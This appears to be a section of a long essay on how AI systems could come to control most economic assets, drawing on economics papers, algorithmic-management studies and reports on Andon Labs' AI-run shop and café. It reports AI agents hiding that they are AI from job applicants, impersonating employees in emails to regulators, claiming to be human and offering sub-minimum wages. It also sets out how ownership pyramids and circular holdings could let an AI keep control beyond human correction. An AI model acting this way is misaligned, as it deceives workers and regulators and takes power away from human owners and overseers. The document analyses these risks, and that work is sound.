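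They imagine the world in 2045 after two decades of 10% annual growth. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition has cut their profit margins to about 1%, so each makes $100 billion. Their combined profit of $400 billion is about 0.06% of the $672 trillion world economy. Most of the benefit goes to their customers, and the authors think wealth might end up less concentrated than it is today.

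But a company with a thin margin on sales can still earn a decent return on its assets. A grocery chain that makes 1% on each sale can do so because it sells its inventory many times a year. If one of the four companies had $1 trillion of assets, its $100 billion profit would be a return of 10%.

The argument also applies only to companies that sell AI models. It makes it unlikely that one developer could buy most of the world's assets with its profits. Thousands of AI-owned warehouses, banks and shipping lines could still hold most assets together, even while competing fiercely. Competition would pass some of their profits on to customers, but many of those customers would be AI-owned companies too.

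Human owners of land and energy might do better, because everyone who builds a data centre needs both. If AI-controlled companies bid against one another for sites, the landlords would get part of the gains and *h* would rise. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive no more than about 5% of world income, and they see few signs of an increase. They expect that share to rise towards 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Land therefore gives its human owners little protection for now, and AI-controlled companies may have bought much of it before that changes.

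### Will human shareholders keep their share?

Many people expect humans to remain the owners however much work AI does. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes one version of this view, taken from an essay on another blog. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, everyone can consult roughly equally good AI advisers. Everyone then earns the same return, so existing fortunes grow at the same rate and today's inequality lasts for ever.

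On this prediction, *a* equals *h* in the notation above, and the AI-held share stays where it started. That requires equal saving as well as equal returns, because human investors who earn the same 7% as AI-owned companies but spend part of it fall behind. It also requires advisers that work for their clients.

Trammell and Patel do allow for differences in saving, and they reach a less stable result. They argue that capital accumulation has historically been self-correcting. When a workshop has more hammers than workers to use them, another hammer adds little, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. If robots can replace the workers, this correction stops. In the long run, almost everything would then belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They mean people and charitable trusts, and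 they treat AI systems as capital that humans own.

An AI-owned company could have every quality on Trammell and Patel's list except a large starting fortune. It could save all its income, and its founder could program it to follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk on each investment to maximise long-run growth. Trammell and Patel mention that getting an AI to commit to a policy may be much easier than getting a human to do so. If their model is right and the law lets AI hold property through companies, there is no obvious reason the heirs in their story should be human.

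The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection most directly in his critique *Dos Capital*. He lists the essay's unstated assumptions, chiefly that humans remain the main holders of capital and that governments keep respecting their property claims. He writes that if AI systems may own capital, they end up controlling all of it. He finds it funny that the essay discusses charitable trusts as a growing owner of capital but not AI systems. In a comment under the essay, Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly predicted that the human share of capital would go to roughly zero.

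Mowshowitz concludes too quickly that AI would end up with "all of it". He says that the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, but a human investor can give her AI the same instructions. To pull ahead, AI-owned companies would need either better systems than people can buy or lower spending than people. They are fairly likely to spend less, but pulling ahead that way took 230 years in the thrift example above.

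Albrecht's criticism of the essay is about a different question, whether workers' share of income would fall to zero. He thinks this requires either machines that can replace people perfectly in every task or capital that accumulates without limit. He thinks capital's share could instead level off at 60% or 70% of income. In that case, people would still earn wages and could save some of them, which would raise *h*.

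Kulveit credits his prediction to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that people would lose their share even if they owned all the capital at the start and everyone obeyed the law. Millidge's precedent is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled the government at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two it was a minor force, because factories had overtaken farmland as the main form of wealth. Landowners competed with one another for tenants and knew little about manufacturing, so they couldn't charge a factory owner close to what a site was worth to him.

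Millidge thinks the aristocrats would have found it hard to solve this problem by buying shares in everything, because most growth in such a period comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in. His point applies fully to AI-owned companies, because even an index fund that holds part of every listed company in the world can't hold part of a company that has no shares.

Millidge calculates that if existing owners lose just 1% of the value to newcomers in each "round" of growth, their share would shrink geometrically, halving after 69 rounds. He believes newcomers probably took more than half in past transitions. At 50% a round, the old owners would be left with about 6% after four rounds.

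This calculation assumes that value moves only from humans to AI-owned companies. Suppose instead that in each round humans lose 1% of their holdings to those companies, and the companies lose 4% of theirs to humans through taxes, lawsuits and bad deals. The human share then settles at 80%. Millidge would need to show that value flows to AI faster than it flows back. The example of the aristocracy can't establish that, because revolutions, land reform and death duties took many estates, although he notes that the same decline happened peacefully in many countries.

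Millidge's argument also depends on independent AI agents that can keep what they earn. Unlike the manufacturers who overtook the aristocrats, AI systems have no legal right to own a factory, so they would have to rely on something like Bayern's companies. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents, because controllable ones are more useful. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. He also expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, and thinks people would probably live better than they do now even as their share shrank.

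### Control without a change of owner

AI-controlled companies could come to hold most assets much faster if existing companies let AI run them. The assets would stay in the same companies, so AI-run companies would not have to outgrow the others. If 5% of the assets still under human management passed to AI management each year, AI would control half of the assets that humans manage today in about fourteen years. Each company would only need to find the change profitable, as the battery maker in Alexander's post did.

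Millidge thinks humans would probably lose control of companies before they lost ownership. Shareholders already know far less than managers about the companies they own. AI managers would widen this gap, since they could work faster and handle more information than the people supervising them. He thinks the practical point of no return might come while humans still owned nearly everything on paper.

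This route is more plausible than a century of faster growth, because it doesn't require a gap in returns to last through decades of competition. It leads to an economy of companies that AI runs but humans still own, so the owners could dismiss the AI managers if they acted together. Most owners would probably leave that to the funds that hold their shares, and the funds would have the same reasons as everyone else to let AI make the decisions. A pensioner would then depend on an AI-run fund to vote against the AI managers of the companies it invests in.

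## Why would such an economy employ people, and how do AI systems manage them today?

An AI system able to run a warehouse might also direct robots that pack the boxes, and in both Alexander's and Harari's accounts people have little work left to do. But the scenario depends on most people having jobs like the packer's. A two-century-old argument from economics implies that she could keep her job, though possibly at very low pay.

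### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour a robot can pack 100 boxes or repair 20 phones, while a human packer can pack 10 boxes or repair one phone. The robot is better at both jobs, so a company with robots seems to have no reason to hire the packer.

But the company doesn't have unlimited robots. Each hour she packs saves a robot six minutes of packing, and in six minutes the robot can repair two phones. Working alone, she could repair only one phone in that hour. If the company pays her more than the value of one repair and less than the value of two, both sides gain. Packing is her *comparative advantage*, meaning the job at which she gives up less than the robot does. To pack ten boxes, she gives up one repair and the robot gives up two. David Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its neighbours make everything more efficiently.

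This doesn't guarantee her a wage she can live on. If a repair sells for $30, the company can pay her up to $60 an hour. If robots multiply until a repair sells for 30 cents, it can pay her at most 60 cents an hour. She would still gain from the job, because she would make only 30 cents an hour repairing phones by herself. But cheap phone repairs wouldn't help her much to afford rent or groceries, because housing and food need land and energy, which the companies that own the robots also want.

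The example leaves out the work of managing her. Someone has to give her instructions, check her boxes and rearrange the shifts when she is ill. If that takes resources worth seven minutes of robot time for every hour she works, the company does better without her, because employing her saves only six.

### Pay and the price of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what might happen to her pay in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work if they have enough *compute* (computing power), and that the world's compute will keep growing without limit. He counts the energy that physical work needs as part of compute. For any one kind of work, the amount that people and computers do together is

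*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that companies spend on this work, and *α* is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labour. In the example above, *α* is six minutes of robot time for an hour of packing and three minutes for an hour of repairs.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and his examples include energy, logistics and feeding people. *Supplementary* work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He finds that companies eventually automate all bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is of this kind, total output becomes

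*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *c*₁*H*₁ + *c*₂*H*₂ + …)

Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy, *A* is the output from one unit of it, and *H*₁ is the number of workers with a particular skill. *c*₁ is the compute needed to replicate one of those workers at the task they can do that requires the most compute. Each of them earns *A* × *c*₁. The packer therefore earns what a robot could produce in the six minutes she saves it, which is the top of the range in the earlier example.

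People who do supplementary work earn less than the computing that could replace them would cost. If they earned more, companies would automate their jobs. A human waiter, for example, might keep his job forever because replacing him would cost more than his wages.

Restrepo explains why robots would pack boxes as well as repair phones, even though Ricardo's reasoning might seem to suggest that they should leave the packing to people. If robots did only repairs and people did all the packing, the number of repaired phones would grow every year while the number of packed boxes stayed the same, and the shortage of packed boxes would limit everything else. So companies would use robots for packing too, and people would pack alongside them for a wage set by the robots' costs.

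In this model, wages stay above zero because compute always has some value. But they stop rising while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

It could take 13 to 20 years for the world's AI computers to have enough capacity to do as much work as people. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which for eight billion people comes to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the capacity of all the world's AI computers at about 10^22 operations a second. The 13 to 20 years assumes that an AI needs as much compute as a brain to do a person's job, and that capacity doubles every year. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

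Restrepo also shows that total wages would not fall below what workers earned before AI. If the workers of one town refused to use AI and went on producing everything for one another, they would earn their old wages. In an efficient market, workers outside must earn at least that much, or moving people into such towns would raise total output. This applies to workers as a group, but pay in a particular trade can still drop suddenly when software takes over the last task that only its members could do.

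The argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce, as Restrepo acknowledges. For example, a town that needs farmland has to outbid data centres for it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages eventually decline when they add a fixed resource such as land to their own model. If there is also a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages surge and then collapse, even before AI can do every task.

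Restrepo replies that people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In an AI-owned economy, people mostly wouldn't own those other factors. The packer would rent her flat from the same chain of companies that employed her, and those companies would keep any increase in the land's value.

### Jobs that need a body or a signature

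People find it easy to pick up a soft bag without crushing it and hard to multiply long numbers. The reverse is true for computers, which is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this to Restrepo's equations by assuming that physical work takes more compute to automate (a higher *α*). If physical bottleneck tasks need enough compute relative to what is available, people keep doing them for a long time and keep a share of income, so a packer's job might outlast an accountant's. If no amount of compute is enough, people keep doing these tasks forever.

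The law reserves other jobs for humans. American corporations need human directors, for example, and an AI can't sign a lease in its own name. In Restrepo's notation, such rules make *α* infinite, however good the software is.

But such a rule doesn't make the job well paid. A surgeon earns a lot partly because few people have the licence. Almost any adult can sign a lease, so a company that needs only a signature can hire whoever will sign for the least money. That person also has little reason to ask what the company does.

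### Software as the boss

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to hire, schedule, rate, pay or dismiss workers. Millions of people have worked under it for a decade, mostly at companies with human owners and many human managers. It has already made some decisions hard to contest.

Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark interviewed Uber drivers and read their online forums for a 2016 study. Uber's app assigned the rides and set the fares, and drivers with low ratings could lose access to it. Drivers who complained by email often received template replies from support staff, who usually had not made the decision in question.

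In Amazon's warehouses, software tracks how fast each worker handles items. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said the system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors, although supervisors could override it. Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year.

Some workers have gone to court. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. The drivers had an advantage over the packer because they knew which company was directing their work and it had an office in the Netherlands.

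The European Union's Platform Work Directive tries to make such disputes easier to win. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. If a platform controls how people work, the law will presume that it employs them unless the platform can prove otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, while the final text lets national governments choose the conditions. Platforms must also tell workers how their algorithms manage them. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for written reasons and a review.

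Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. With eight weeks left, many seem likely to miss the deadline. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech draft law would apply from January 2027, a month after the deadline. In May, DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that the German government was still drafting its law. A delivery rider in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

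The directive would do little for the packer even if every country met the deadline, because she works in an ordinary warehouse and, according to DLA Piper, Germany has no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. Her supervisor could also satisfy the requirement for a human decision just by signing every dismissal that arrived by email, much as Uber's reviewers did, and he might know less about the reasons than they did. One Czech provision would be more useful against a chain of foreign companies, because it would require platforms with workers in the country to register with the labour inspectorate wherever they were incorporated.

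### Andon Market

Uber's and Amazon's software does part of a manager's job, while Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gives AI agents entire businesses to run and watches what happens. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can use tools such as email, a phone line and a bank card. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease on a shop in 2026 at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April, with Luna under instructions to make a profit.

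The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. TechFeed, summarising an article from The Decoder, names the more recent Claude Opus 4.8. The founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they planned to switch to newer models, so both reports may be right for different months.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI, explaining that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good applicants. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that when one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face,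 Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have one.

People have applied to work for an AI without knowing it, which meets a small part of the scenario's third condition, but they were unaware only for the length of a phone call. Luna's staff know that their manager is an AI, and they are employed by a company that humans own. Nobody has yet shown that an AI could hide what it is from its employees for a year.

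The dismissal that made the shop famous was much less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Luna had written a staff handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further ones. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six and let the other 11 pass because it no longer had the handbook in the information it worked from. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action.

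Luna recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. The company wrote that "Luna needed a nudge from us" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026). Humans reviewed the recommendation, and a human told the worker about the dismissal. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

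The founders and their staff kept most of the tasks that involve legal responsibility:

| Task | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | Chose the stock, prices, hours and decoration | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Hiring | Wrote the adverts, held the interviews, chose the staff | Employed the staff and guaranteed their pay |
| Shifts | Drew up the rota | Arranged the pay when Luna cancelled a shift |
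| Dismissal | Recommended it when asked | Prompted the review, checked the result, told the worker |

Luna, an AI, runs Andon Market but owns nothing, and Andon Labs could close the shop at any time. The shop's website nevertheless describes it as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as "Owner".

Accounts differ on what it is like to work there. An employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, relaying an article in Time, reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Luna can see still images from a security camera. Claw Times relays an NBC News report that Luna tightened the rules on phones after noticing an employee using one in a quiet hour. Petersson himself called this dystopian.

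Luna's staff can at least argue with it, which an Uber driver can't do with a rating system. A language model will discuss the rota with anyone who writes to it, and it may change its decision. Workers can therefore contest decisions more easily, but they can't rely as much on the changes they win, because the model may lose track of what it agreed to.

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, or roughly $15,000 a month. Half of that goes on rent, which an AI manager doesn't reduce, though it does save the owner a salary. In August the shop had still not turned a profit. In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGate report of a visit that found no customers. Andon Labs says that it never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager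 In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop other than marketing for the start-up. That is a good reason to distrust the company's claims of historic firsts, although most of the embarrassing details also come from the company.

### A café and some vending machines

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm with an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Fortune (2026) describes Mona as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Humans make the coffee, but Mona advertised the barista jobs, read applicants' CVs, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

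In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of these orders and of the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's purchases.

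PYMNTS reports in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An inspector who receives such an email has no reason to suspect that the named person didn't write it.

The boom in that title refers to 44,000 kronor of revenue in two weeks. When a reporter visited in early June for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000. Some of the money presumably went on equipment the café still has, so the trading loss may be smaller than the 94% fall suggests. The café was still losing money that day.

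The longest-running of these trials is Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a better model, a customer database and tools for tracking stock and sending payment links, and added sites in New York and London. The loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web.

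Claudius remained easy to fool about contracts, security threats and people pretending to be someone else. When the Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Claudius was also a poor employer. According to Anthropic's report on the second phase, when someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

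Bayern imagined vending machines that would pay people to restock them, and Andon Labs already has something close to this. Its agents decide what to sell and where to buy it, and they can ask humans for help with ordering or restocking. Andon Labs charges the agents a fee for this help, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Because Andon Labs also set up the business that pays the fee, the arrangement only loosely resembles a labour market.

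The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up where his colleagues were AI agents, and documented it in his podcast Shell Game. The start-up took on a human intern. Like Backlund and Petersson, Ratliff was there to deal with the consequences.

### Errands for AI agents

AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. An agent posts a task, such as collecting a parcel or visiting a restaurant, then chooses a person and pays them, often in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that contract and labour law have no rules for hiring by an AI agent, because no legal system recognises the agent as a person. If an agent fails to pay, the worker would have to find the human or company behind it.

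RentAHuman's own numbers overstate how much work people do there. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered humans, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants and remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

Many of the customers may not be AI agents either. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job posts and found that 99 came through the channels software uses to connect to the site. This is a rough count of agents, because a person can write a script that uses those channels and an agent can fill in a web form.

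Mehta and Deshkumar also found six kinds of abuse among the posts, including credential fraud and identity impersonation. In these cases the worker may be selling a verified identity more than labour. When a bank or website requires a human, $20 is enough to hire one. This is another example of the cheap signature, and it matters more to the scenario than the parcels do, because an AI-owned company could pass many legal checks by hiring people who each see only one small task. The volumes so far are tiny.

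### How far from running a firm unaided?

An AI-owned company would have to make decisions without human prompting. At Andon Market, every important decision so far has followed a human prompt, according to The Next Web. Without the founders, Luna would probably have kept employing the worker who was late and kept paying the rent. At $7,500 a month, rent alone would use up $100,000 in just over 13 months.

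Luna's work was also unreliable in ways that customers noticed. Two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June to buy two mugs, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the human employee to take payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

Models have done better in simulation. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending business to run for a year. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have probably beaten $8,000. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. A simulated business is easier to run than a real shop, however, because the model doesn't have to deal with regulators or staff.

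The trials may underestimate what the best systems can do now, because Luna and Mona started with models from early 2026. It is also hard for anyone to make money from a small shop on an expensive street. An agent that sold software or advertising would have no shop rent or physical stock. Project Vend improved a great deal when Anthropic gave Claudius ordinary business tools, so some of the earlier failures came from not having them. Petersson expects AI to eventually run entire companies and become an employer in its own right.

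He also doubts that workers would keep the protection they have now. Andon Labs guarantees its staff's pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but the company conceded in its launch announcement, quoted by Claw Times, that such guarantees will become "intractable". The guarantees cost little when a start-up with investors employs a handful of people and treats the losses as research.

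For now, these businesses rely heavily on their staff. The baristas in Stockholm were in the kitchen, so they caught mistakes that Mona could not see. Catching such mistakes is a reason for an AI-run company to employ people that Ricardo's example doesn't include, and it applies even where a robot could do the physical work. But this reason weakens as the AI systems improve, and a company that kept people mainly to catch errors would need fewer of them every year.

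## How do layers of ownership hide who is in control?

The baristas in Stockholm know that an AI manages them and that Andon Labs set up the café. The warehouse packer has no such information about her employer. To get it, she would have to trace the ownership from the staffing firm to the holding company, then to a fund in a second country and an entity in a third. Even if she found the right owner at each step, she might still not learn who makes the decisions.

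### Owners who don't decide

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's total wealth, no shareholder owned enough shares to direct the business. The managers picked the candidates for the board, the shareholders sent in their votes, and the board kept the managers in their jobs. A shareholder who disliked this could do little except sell her shares.

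In 1999, Rafael La Porta and two colleagues examined 27 wealthy economies and found that a family or the state usually controlled even the large companies, often through a chain of other companies.

In the property-rights theory of the firm that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986, the owner of an asset is whoever may decide the matters that contracts leave open, since no contract covers everything that might happen. Economists call this power *residual control rights*. If a flood closes the road to a warehouse and no contract mentions floods, the owner decides what happens to the stock.

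An AI system that runs a warehouse has no right to the final say, because the owner can overrule it. But if a flood hits at night and the AI reroutes forty lorries before the owner wakes up, she can only decide whether to reverse the change, and after a hundred such nights she may stop checking.

### Why AI moves decisions to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the same theory to predict where control will go as AI improves. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can run an economy, because too much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot.

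One example is a café chain. A local manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, since she benefits even if she falls out with the chain. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all, but it lacks her knowledge. As long as only she has that knowledge, it is better in the model for her to own the café. Once software can extract it from sales data, headquarters can have the knowledge and still coordinate the cafés.

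Headquarters also needs to be able to process all this information. In the model, central ownership is more efficient whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is how many of them headquarters can handle at once. *λ* is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters coordinates the cafés. *α* is the share of that effort's value she could get without headquarters.

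With 21 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, coordination must make effort at least 3.66 times as productive for this condition to favour central ownership if headquarters can handle only seven cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 21, the threshold falls to 1.22. Central ownership may be worthwhile even below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The early evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan", which would also describe the packer's supervisor. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. As Brynjolfsson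 and Hitzig say, this is consistent with their theory, but mergers and cheap imports probably account for some of the increase.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons for decisions to stay local. People still read faces better than machines do, rare situations leave little data to learn from, and some laws require a human decision. A distant controller can also be too slow. A signal takes between about 4 and 21 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long, so a rover has to decide for itself. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

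The model doesn't cover who controls headquarters. If only an AI can keep track of all 21 cafés, the chain's shareholders will find that AI as hard to check as the local managers do.

### Funds that vote by software

Most people who own shares own them through a fund, and the fund manager usually casts the votes. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500. An AI system that decided how a few such firms voted could settle many board elections without owning any shares. The savers would still own the shares and receive the dividends.

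By 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business had taken a step in this direction. Fund managers have long paid *proxy advisers*, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote their shares. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the JPMorgan business had dropped both firms and would rely solely on its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Fortune put the client assets at more than $7 trillion. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion for the bank's asset and wealth management arm, and specifies that the change applies to votes at American companies.

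According to Private Banker International, the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. JPMorgan has replaced its advisers, but the portfolio managers are human and can still reject the advice, so "rely solely" overstates the change. The bank's own memo is also the source for the claim that no major investment firm had done this before.

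How much control the AI gains depends on how often the portfolio managers disagree with it. Some fund managers followed the human advisers' recommendations almost automatically, which critics call robo-voting, and they would probably do the same with software. Outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the voting records that American funds have to publish don't show whether a person thought about the vote.

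An AI would hold this kind of control only by permission, since savers can move their money and the fund manager can switch to another system. A chain of companies can give its controller a stronger position.

### Pyramids

A *pyramid* is a chain of companies in which each owns a majority of the one below. Suppose a founder owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C, which owns 51% of D. Outside investors own the other 49% at each level. D runs a business worth $1 billion, and A, B and C have no debts and own nothing except their stakes in the company below.

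| Company | Who holds 51% of it | Value of that 51% |
|---|---|---|
| D | C | $510 million |
| C | B | $260 million |
| B | A | $133 million |
| A | The founder | $68 million |

Suppose a founder owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C, which owns 51% of D, a business worth $1 billion. Her economic share of D is about 6.8%, but she controls it because she can choose A's board, which decides how A votes at B, and so on down the chain. Outside investors own the other $932 million, but she can outvote them. With ten levels instead of four, she could control the same business with a stake worth about $1.2 million.

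An ownerless company directed by an AI could take the founder's place. It could raise money by selling investors 49% of each subsidiary and still keep control.

Pyramids would also let AI-owned companies gain control of half the world's wealth sooner. With four levels, they would have to own only about 3.4% of it. If they start with 0.01% and their wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would reach 3.4% in about 59 years, whereas owning half would take about 92.

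This assumes that investors would buy 49% of nearly everything on these terms, but they have reason to be careful. If the founder moves $1 million from D to another company that she owns outright, her share of D's loss is $68,000, while her other company gains the full $1 million. Courts can stop such transfers, and investors pay less for shares when they expect them.

The layers also make the founder harder to find. D's records show C as its main shareholder, and C's records show B. If the companies are all in different countries, an investigator may need help from four governments, each of which can take months to reply.

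### Circles and nominees

A chain of ownership can also form a circle, in which companies own each other. This can remove human owners altogether, but it can also take control away from people who still keep all the profits.

Anna owns 40% of company A, and company B owns the other 60%. Ben owns 40% of B, and A owns the other 60%. Anna has a direct claim to 40% of A's business. A also owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of A, so she has an indirect claim to another 40% × 36%, and so on round the circle. The total is

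0.4 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + …) = 0.4/(1 − 0.36) = 62.5%

By the same method, Anna has a claim to 37.5% of B's business. Ben has a claim to the remaining 37.5% of A and 62.5% of B, so together they have a claim to all of both businesses. But neither can win a vote, because B's managers cast 60% of the votes at A and A's managers cast 60% at B. The managers can keep one another in office indefinitely. If an AI system decided how both companies voted, Anna and Ben could not replace it even if they acted together.

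Under Delaware's rule for corporations, neither 60% block could vote, so the circle would be broken and Anna would control A and Ben would control B. A circle of LLCs, or of companies from places with weaker rules, would remain intact.

Another layer is the *nominee*, a person or company that appears on paper as a shareholder or director on behalf of someone else. Many nominees have an innocent purpose. Cede & Co., for example, is the registered holder of most shares in American listed companies, so companies don't have to update their share registers after every trade.

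Some layers of ownership exist so that investigators find someone other than the real controller. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. A New Zealand shell company (a company with little or no business of its own) had leased the plane, but there was no record of who controlled the company. According to the New Zealand press, its director worked at a Burger King in Auckland.

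### The 737 shareholders

Ownership links that nobody has hidden can still go unnoticed if nobody puts them together. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) was the first study to map them on a global scale. It traced the owners and holdings of 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database, producing a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ownership links.

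They then calculated how much each shareholder controlled. In their simplest model, whoever owns more than half of a company controls all of it, along with everything that company controls. They weighted companies by revenue and found that 737 shareholders had 80% of the control over all the transnational corporations. A core group of 147 corporations had nearly 40%, and almost fully controlled itself through shares its members owned in one another. About three-quarters of these corporations were banks, funds and other financial companies.

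Critics object that these financial firms mostly hold shares for clients and have little wish to run the companies. Vitali and colleagues reply that some studies have found the opposite, and that the firms could exert control even if they don't. But they acknowledge that no study has shown the core acting as a bloc. The data also predate the financial crisis, and the list of the top 50 shareholders includes Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008.

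The majority rule can also miss who has power. If three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, none has a majority, so under the rule nobody controls it. But any two of them can outvote the third, so the shareholder with 2% is as powerful as either of the others. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each shareholder turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and it gives each of these three a score of one-third. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) applies this idea to whole ownership networks.

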